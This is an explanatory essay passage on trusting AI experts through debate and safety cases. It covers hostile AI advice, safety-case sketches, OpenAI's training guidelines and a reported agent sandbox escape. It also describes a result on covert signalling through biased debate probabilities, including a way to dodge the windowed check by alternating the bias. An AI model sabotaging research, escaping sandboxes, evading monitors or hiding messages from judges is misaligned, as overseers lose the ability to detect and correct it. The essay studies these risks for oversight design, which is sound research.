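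Suppose 40% of patients need the treatment. Treating someone who needs it gains 1, treating someone who doesn't loses 1, and not treating someone gains 0. The designer tells the AI about an attribute that 40% of patients have, but doesn't know how it relates to the treatment. In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly the ones who need treatment and the AI says so, for an average gain of 0.4 per patient.

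A hostile AI could instead claim that none of those patients need treatment and that two thirds of the others do. This claim fits what the designer knows, because two thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer would then treat the 60% who don't need it, for an average loss of 0.6.

The designer can limit the harm by using a rarer attribute. If slightly fewer than 20% of patients have it, the AI can't persuade the designer to treat everyone else. More than 80% of patients lack the attribute, and treating them is worthwhile only if at least half need it. That would be more than 40% of all patients, which contradicts the known figure. A hostile AI can therefore cause at most 20% of patients to receive unnecessary treatment. The table takes the best case for an aligned AI and the worst case for a hostile one.

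| Chance that the AI is hostile | Attribute shared by 40% | Attribute shared by just under 20% | No AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0 |

The 40% attribute is best if the chance of a hostile AI is below one third, and the rarer attribute is best if the chance is between one third and one half. Above one half, the designer should ignore the AI. Partial trust is useful here because the known data rule out few lies. When fewer than a third or more than two thirds of the patients in every known group need treatment, a designer who weighs the aligned and hostile cases by their probability has no reason to compromise, and should give the AI the most useful attribute if it is more likely to be aligned than hostile and otherwise tell it nothing.

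In the invented example with 1,000 decisions, the judge could let the expert make only the 990 small ones. A hostile expert could then make the judge lose at most 990 units, compared with 10,990 if it made every decision. But a truthful expert's advantage over the judge alone would fall from about 3,300 units to about 300, if the expert and the judge are each as accurate on large decisions as on small ones.

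Fudenberg and Liang's limit on the harm works only if the designer knows the true rate of need and requires the AI's claims to match it. Their worst case may be too pessimistic for an expert that cares only about its score, because that expert gains nothing from the judge's losses. But it may still recommend harmful treatment if that earns a good score.

### Convincing a third party

A regulator deciding whether a company may use an AI system is in a similar position to the judge. The company knows more about the system and benefits from approval, so to the regulator it is an untrusted expert. The company can present its evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

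Buhl and colleagues sketch such a case for a system that is slightly better than humans at AI research and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. One copy of the system answers developers' questions but can't run code. The other works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The argument has four main claims.

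| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game well | A proof that efficient good players exist, and signs that training has levelled off | No reliable way to show that the system isn't holding back |
| Good players give wrong answers at most a small share of the time | A proof about the protocol, and tests of human judges | Human judges may share systematic errors, and small errors may change the conclusion |
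| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training on the system's answers and actions | A few errors may do great harm before retraining |
| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | The offline datacentre, regular resets and a limited range of questions | The developer must show how many bad actions serious harm would take |

The case relies on an average error rate in a low-stakes setting. It compares the system with an ideal procedure that would explore every possible argument and counterargument and ask simulated human judges to settle each one. Nobody could run this procedure, but Buhl and colleagues hypothesise that its answers would be mostly correct, and they want debate to reach the same answers with much less computation. Because the procedure relies on human judgment, its answers could differ from a truthful expert's on questions that people systematically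 misjudge.

In the last step, they assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible and that the errors may be coordinated. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in each run between resets, and 10 coordinated bad actions could cause unacceptable harm. An error rate of 0.4% averages eight bad actions per run, which is below the threshold of 10, but it allows 800 over 100 runs, and all of them could fall in the same run. The regulator should therefore ask for a limit on errors within each run.

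Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could yet make a strong argument based on their sketch, but they hope better techniques will fill the gaps. The sketch helps identify which missing evidence matters most, and a developer could combine it with independent arguments, such as ones based on tests of the system's behaviour.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

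OpenAI's guidelines cover training the model to behave well, containing it, and monitoring what it does. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another staff member has to write a dissent report looking for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to deployment.

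A case built on these guidelines relies mainly on limits to what a misbehaving model can do and on monitors that catch misbehaviour early, rather than on how closely the model's answers match a truthful expert's. One important measure is recall, the share of bad actions that the monitors catch. Monitors with 99% recall would still miss 10 out of 1,000 bad actions, and recall could be much lower for new kinds of misbehaviour. The monitors' speed also matters. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what kind of incident the monitors had to catch.

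OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains why the company uses several safeguards at once. OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, and the July incident showed that sandboxing alone is not enough. If a sandbox fails in one attempt in 100 and the monitors miss one escape in 100, one attempt in 10,000 leads to an undetected escape. That figure assumes the failures are independent, but a model that can find a way out may also be better at avoiding detection.

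A dissent report gives senior leaders an opposing argument, much as debate does for a judge, but the leaders still work for the company that wants to continue training. The guidelines would also give auditors enough access to verify the safety case. Without that access, a regulator would see only the evidence the company chose to present. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports a later proposal that developers across the industry show they have sufficient safeguards, starting with reliable monitoring, before building more powerful systems.

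### When the expert chooses which truths to tell

A judge can reach the right verdict and still come away with beliefs the expert wanted to plant. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who argues that it is unsafe also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance. If there is plenty of true evidence that the bridge is unsafe, the debater can pick the evidence that also points to poor maintenance. The verdict is correct, but the judge may also form an opinion about who is at fault, which the debate never tested.

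In their model, the expert has a task, such as winning the debate, and a hidden aim. Among the strategies that win often enough, the expert chooses one that serves the hidden aim well. An accuracy criterion limits how often the expert gives wrong answers but leaves this choice open.

Holland and colleagues apply the model to the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states, at each step, the probability that a person would say yes. The protocol has to tolerate small errors because neither debater can estimate these probabilities exactly. Alice uses this tolerance to signal the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question. She raises every probability by a small amount Δ if the answer is yes and lowers it by Δ if the answer is no. When Δ is small enough, an honest Bob almost never has grounds to object, and Alice's chance of winning barely changes.

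Each step then reveals very little, but the information builds up. Holland and colleagues measure it in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds. They prove that the transcript reveals at least a constant times

h × min(1, Δ²T) bits

where h is the judge's initial uncertainty about the hidden question and T is the number of steps. The information grows in proportion to the number of steps until it has mostly settled the question. It works like a slightly biased coin, whose bias is invisible after a few flips but becomes clear after enough of them.

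With the most stable kind of argument (K = 1), the theorem covers values of Δ up to about 0.04 percentage points. If the hidden question has even odds and we ignore the constant, the transcript reveals about a tenth of a bit after 580,000 steps and most of the answer after about 5.8 million. Halving Δ quadruples these step counts. The effect is therefore small unless the argument is very long, but the protocol is meant for long arguments.

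The theorem supports a narrower conclusion than the bridge example does. In the theorem, Alice makes her probabilities slightly wrong, by too little for Bob to challenge, rather than choosing among true statements. The paper's appendix has a case closer to the bridge example, in which a program has to find any one of several marked entries in a list. By searching one half of the list more often, the program can send a message through which entry it returns, even though every entry it returns is correct.

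Revealing information is not always harmful, and the judge may be glad to learn about the maintenance problem. The measure counts how much information about the hidden question is in the transcript, whether or not the judge notices it or draws the right conclusion. Harm is more likely if the judge later bases a decision on an impression from the transcript without hearing the other side. Buhl and colleagues recognise a related gap in their safety case, where a debate over whether a paper contains false claims might not catch one that is accurate but subtly misleading.

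As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a pattern as well as a single step. The judge averages the differences between Alice's probabilities and people's actual answers over the last W steps, which tends to cancel honest errors but not a constant bias in one direction. Alice wins at least 60% of the time if she reports honestly on a question where her claim is true, and less than 1% of the time if her bias is above a threshold that shrinks with the square root of W.

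The window must cover about 256 steps to catch a bias of 0.04 percentage points when K is 1. If the judge tested each of them as thoroughly as the original protocol tests one disputed step, the challenge would take about 5 billion human answers. In a longer debate, a smaller bias can reveal the same amount, so W would have to grow in proportion to the length of the debate.

Alice could also signal yes by raising her probabilities on odd-numbered steps and lowering them on even-numbered ones, and signal no by doing the reverse. The average difference would stay near zero. Holland and colleagues claim only that the remedy limits the strategy they studied, not that it keeps the hidden information out of the transcript. They also suggest shorter debates, restricted access to transcripts and less precise probabilities, but each could affect whether the judge reaches the right answer.

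### A criterion for each use

The table summarizes the choices for each use. In every case, an expert who says only true things may still influence the judge's beliefs about other questions.

| Use | Comparison | Measure | Coverage | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score answers during training | The best lie the expert can find | Share of questions on which the truth scores higher | Average over the questions that arise, with continued retraining | Verdicts during training and use | The model holds back, or training rewards some lies |
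| Accept one irreversible action | Refusing the action | Chance of accepting a harmful action | This action, whatever strategy the expert uses | Repeated checks, and good proposals refused | The judge has a blind spot, or refusing is also harmful |
| Decide whether to delegate | What the judge would do otherwise | Expected gain after costs | The kinds of decision delegated | Fees, the judge's time, and help lost by restricting the expert | The judge misjudges the expert's motives or abilities |
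| Convince a third party that a system is safe | The level of risk the third party accepts | Number of errors compared with the number that would cause serious harm, or the share of bad actions caught in time | Every run and setting the argument covers | Evidence, independent review and delays | The developer leaves out bad evidence, or several safeguards fail together |
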